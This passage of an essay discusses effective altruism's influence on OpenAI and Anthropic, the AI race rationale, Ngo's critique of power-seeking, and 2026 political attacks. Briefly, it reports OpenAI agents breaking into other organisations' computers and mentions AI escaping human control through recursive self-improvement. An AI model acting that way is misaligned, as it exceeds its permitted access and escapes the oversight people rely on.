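The staff protested, and Altman was back in five days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. The following year OpenAI disbanded its team for keeping superintelligent AI under control, less than a year after launching it. A writer for Lawfare called this "wildly irresponsible".

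In May 2026 Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and a former chief technology officer testified in Musk's suit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them, according to a lawyer's summary in The Mendocino Voice. Altman disagreed. The judge dismissed the suit after an advisory jury sided with the company. Musk had accused Altman of turning a charity into a business without Musk's knowledge, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

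Altman's firing is weak evidence that effective altruists were trying to take control, because directors who can't believe their chief executive have reason to act whatever they think about AI. It is better evidence that a board seat gives limited power. The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but the company could not run without its staff, and most of the staff wanted him back.

The forum participant who had reviewed the old messages said that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged other leaders to think about them. He named no decision that had come out differently as a result, partly because he wasn't sure what he could legally share. There is little public evidence that the grant met the test Open Philanthropy set itself in 2017. If the grant did speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, the harm falls on everybody, including the vast majority who had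 never heard of Open Philanthropy.

### Anthropic and the case for racing

In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues from OpenAI founded a competitor, Anthropic, to build advanced AI more safely. The company has called this "a calculated bet", in a passage the forum commenter kouteiheika quotes to mock it. Anthropic's reasoning is that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better for careful developers to lead.

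Anthropic's founders have close ties to effective altruism but don't accept the name. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who now works at the company. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Time magazine found links to the movement among many of Anthropic's early staff and funders. But in 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother insists that he isn't a member. They may be sincere, but the distance is also convenient for a company that sells to people who dislike the movement, and it leaves outsiders unsure whose priorities the company follows.

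On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and reject what they describe as its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the organisers' three charges:

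- Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could escape human control. It also presents this work to investors as one of its main advantages.
- In February 2026 it dropped its promises to pause development even if its competitors did not.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories agree on little else. They include Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns against dangerous AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. Another signatory, Geoffrey Irving, is chief scientist of Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far. That money comes mostly from Tuna and Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic. An AI safety researcher can evidently take their foundation's money and still attack Anthropic, so the movement's network is less unified than its enemies suppose.

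The charge that should worry outsiders most is that Anthropic dropped its promise to stop regardless of what its competitors do. Such a promise is valuable because it still applies when stopping is expensive. Without it, outsiders have to trust the company to judge when the danger is too great.

The lobbying charge is harder to assess. In October a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked to the press. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger in some ways than an existing proposal and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying. Cimino said the draft turned ideas the company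 had published for months into legal language and left out some it would like to see become law. Mowshowitz answered that by circulating a bill, a company shows what it would settle for.

Anthropic's defenders can point to things it has done to its own disadvantage. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its AI, which led to a damaging quarrel with the administration. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Amodei has differed from the rest of the industry in calling for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release. Mowshowitz credits the company with bold stands, an unusual governance structure and a fairly strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate.

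The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, not including Anthropic. But OpenAI did best on assessing risks, and Anthropic was one of several companies that had banned military uses of their AI and then gradually reversed course. Even some sympathetic insiders sound uneasy. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), former Anthropic employee Ivan Vendrov described the "fear-greed complex" that had paralysed him at the company.

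The main defence is that Anthropic can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others would. Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a competitor builds superintelligence first and 10 percent if Anthropic does, and that entering the race gives Anthropic a 30 percent chance of being first. Entering then lowers the risk by

0.3 × (20 − 10) = 3 percentage points

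That is a good bet only if the extra competition adds less than 3 points of risk by making everyone hurry. Nobody knows any of these figures, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of how much safer it is than its competitors. Other companies can reason the same way, but they can't all be safer than one another. If five enter and each adds 2 points of risk, the total rises by 10 points.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described this trap at the company. "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", he said, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Hoffman described a similar attitude in 2017, though he was criticising a moral philosophy rather than a company.

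In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (2026) argues that anyone who builds dangerous technology in order to build it more safely than a competitor would must also do everything possible to end the race. He doesn't claim to know whether building it is wrong. He complains that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him whether AI could kill all humans. However, Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan have joined more than 1,000 AI workers in backing an international effort to find ways of slowing AI down. Such an effort would give non-members a say, which a single company can't do just by being careful.

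### Ngo's warning about seeking power

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and prefers to hire and fund people who already worry about AI. Ngo accepted that every group has to do some of this, but he thought the AI safety community did more of it than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions by results, feel that time is short and focus on elites.

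Outsiders can't see motives, so they resist anyone who seems to be gathering power. Ngo's examples were public criticism of billionaire donors, news stories that treated AI safety as a kind of conspiracy, and the rise of a movement to speed up AI. He expected struggles for control of AI to get worse as more people realised how valuable that control was, and to attract people who are very good at winning them.

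He proposed two remedies, legitimacy and competence. The community could earn legitimacy by informing the public and by helping to design safeguards against anyone gaining too much power through AI. Competence matters because, as the dangers become obvious, officials' ability to handle a confusing emergency becomes more important than whether they already worried about AI. He later added that people should stop thinking it is their job to ensure that everything goes well, because that belief leads them to try to control anybody who might spoil the plan. Hoffman had reached nearly the same conclusion from the case of Alice and Bob.

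OpenAI's board crisis fits Ngo's distinction well. Toner and her colleagues had formal power over the company, but they had not persuaded its staff that they were entitled to use it.

Several readers found it strange to hear this from Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, a company trying to build the most powerful technology in history. One said that much of what he called power-seeking was people trying to stop his employer. Ngo replied in the essay that everyone already expects companies to seek power and distrusts them for it. That is true, but the two cases aren't equal, because a campaign to restrain a company usually takes less power from outsiders than the company would.

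Another reader doubted that AI safety groups seek power more than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society did. Ngo had no measurements and said that movements differ in too many ways to compare easily. His argument mostly holds without the comparison, since a group can provoke resistance even if others seek power more.

The sharpest exchange concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Its staff had discussed building an AI just strong enough to stop anyone from building a more dangerous one. Defenders said that this was far from taking over the world, and that recommending such a step to a government gives the institute itself almost no power. Ngo answered that the distinction matters little to outsiders, who cannot check what someone with that much power would do next. This seems right for outsiders, since they could not enforce a promise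 to use overwhelming power only once and only for good.

A commenter argued that people who still don't take the risk from AI seriously probably lack some important skills, though this was truer of scientists at AI companies than of policymakers in Washington. Ngo thought that people who do take it seriously tend to be worse at acting fast in complicated situations, because that talent seldom goes with a talent for abstract ideas. Someone else suggested that the community should get better at winning power struggles, which might bring a few more victories but would give outsiders even better reason to be suspicious.

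A later reviewer gave the essay a score of zero. The reviewer argued that American politics turns any prominent issue into a fight between the parties, and that supporters of AI safety need public attention to pass laws, so the issue was going to become divisive however modestly they behaved. The events of autumn 2026 gave this view some support.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Other industry leaders agreed, and chip stocks fell. President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, and the Defense Department posted a picture of him with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the post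 as part of a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The following week, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026). The adviser, who doesn't work for the White House, wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". He named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement, and called their connections "The Anthropic knot".

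Impartial donors usually send money abroad, and many Americans would object to that even if it were described fairly, without the memo's false implication that these donors value foreigners above citizens. The adviser has found a real disagreement, the same one Vance raised when he invoked the order of love. It has little to do with whether AI is dangerous, since an AI catastrophe would kill Americans too.

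Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, report other motives for the campaign. They see it as a way to discredit worries about AI before those worries lead to laws. The administration feared losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that AI shares had lifted. The Pentagon was also in a contract dispute with Anthropic, during which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth joked about "defective altruism". The movement's makeup makes it an easy target. In a 2024 survey, 70 percent of its members leaned left, three quarters were white and more than two thirds were men.

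The attack doesn't seem to have calmed public fears about AI. Nolan and Forlini cite a poll taken after the attack began, in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

Singer (2026) replied on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. He wrote that donors following GiveWell's advice had given $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives, while the administration had cut aid to the world's poorest people. He also said effective altruists had warned about disobedient AI a decade before OpenAI's agents began breaking into other organisations' computers. Singer is persuasive about the movement's charity and foresight. But he also credits effective altruists with inspiring the leaders of AI companies to call for a slower pace, which is the kind of influence that troubles their critics, and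 he doesn't discuss who should check it.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told a reporter that some of effective altruism's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He added that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. That was true for most of the movement's history, but Coefficient Giving now expects to spend about as much on AI safety in 2026 as Good Ventures has committed to GiveWell's recommendations. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement has no leader. This makes the movement harder to capture, but it also means that people who object to its influence have no particular person to complain to.

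Criticism also came from the left. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) ridicules Trump's conspiracy theory but thinks the movement has worse faults than exaggerating the dangers of AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that rich technology executives embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy and hoarding of wealth they already wanted. The charge of hoarding fits badly with donors who have given away more than $4 billion, though it fits better with promises like those of Anthropic's founders, which so far have no dates or recipients. Even billionaires who give away everything still decide alone how the money is spent.

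### Complaints on behalf of outsiders, and others

Some of these attacks would make sense only to someone who already disliked the movement, but others describe a loss to people who never joined it.

| Complaint | Who makes it | What outsiders could lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies risk everyone's life without asking | Soares, Coxon and the MisAnthropic signatories | Their lives, and any say in the risk |
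| AI companies shape regulation to suit themselves | David Sacks and the MisAnthropic signatories | Cheaper or better AI from competitors, and stronger laws |
| Slowing AI would help China and hurt investors | The Trump administration | Savings and national security |
| Rich donors decide too much | Gyauch-Lewis | A say in how great wealth affects them |
| Effective altruists are odd and mostly left-wing | The White House memo | Nothing by itself |

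Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, says that Anthropic talks about safety so that the coming rules will burden its competitors. He has his own reasons to oppose regulation, but he could still be right. Tegmark and Soares, who want much stricter rules, also put their names to the charge of "self-serving regulation", and a complaint deserves more attention when people with opposite interests make it.

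The administration's concern about China and share prices also reflects outsiders' interests, since most Americans with pensions own some shares and all Americans depend on national defence. But those interests have to be weighed against the chance of a catastrophe, and calling the danger a hoax leaves that chance out of the comparison.

Driving effective altruists out of politics would not give ordinary people more control over AI. The companies would keep making the same decisions, with fewer critics on their boards and staff. A law requiring outside tests before release would do more for voters who trust neither Anthropic nor its opponents. Amodei says he wants such a law. The administration, which accuses his company of ignoring Americans, has resisted regulating AI. Congress would still have to make sure that Anthropic didn't write the tests.
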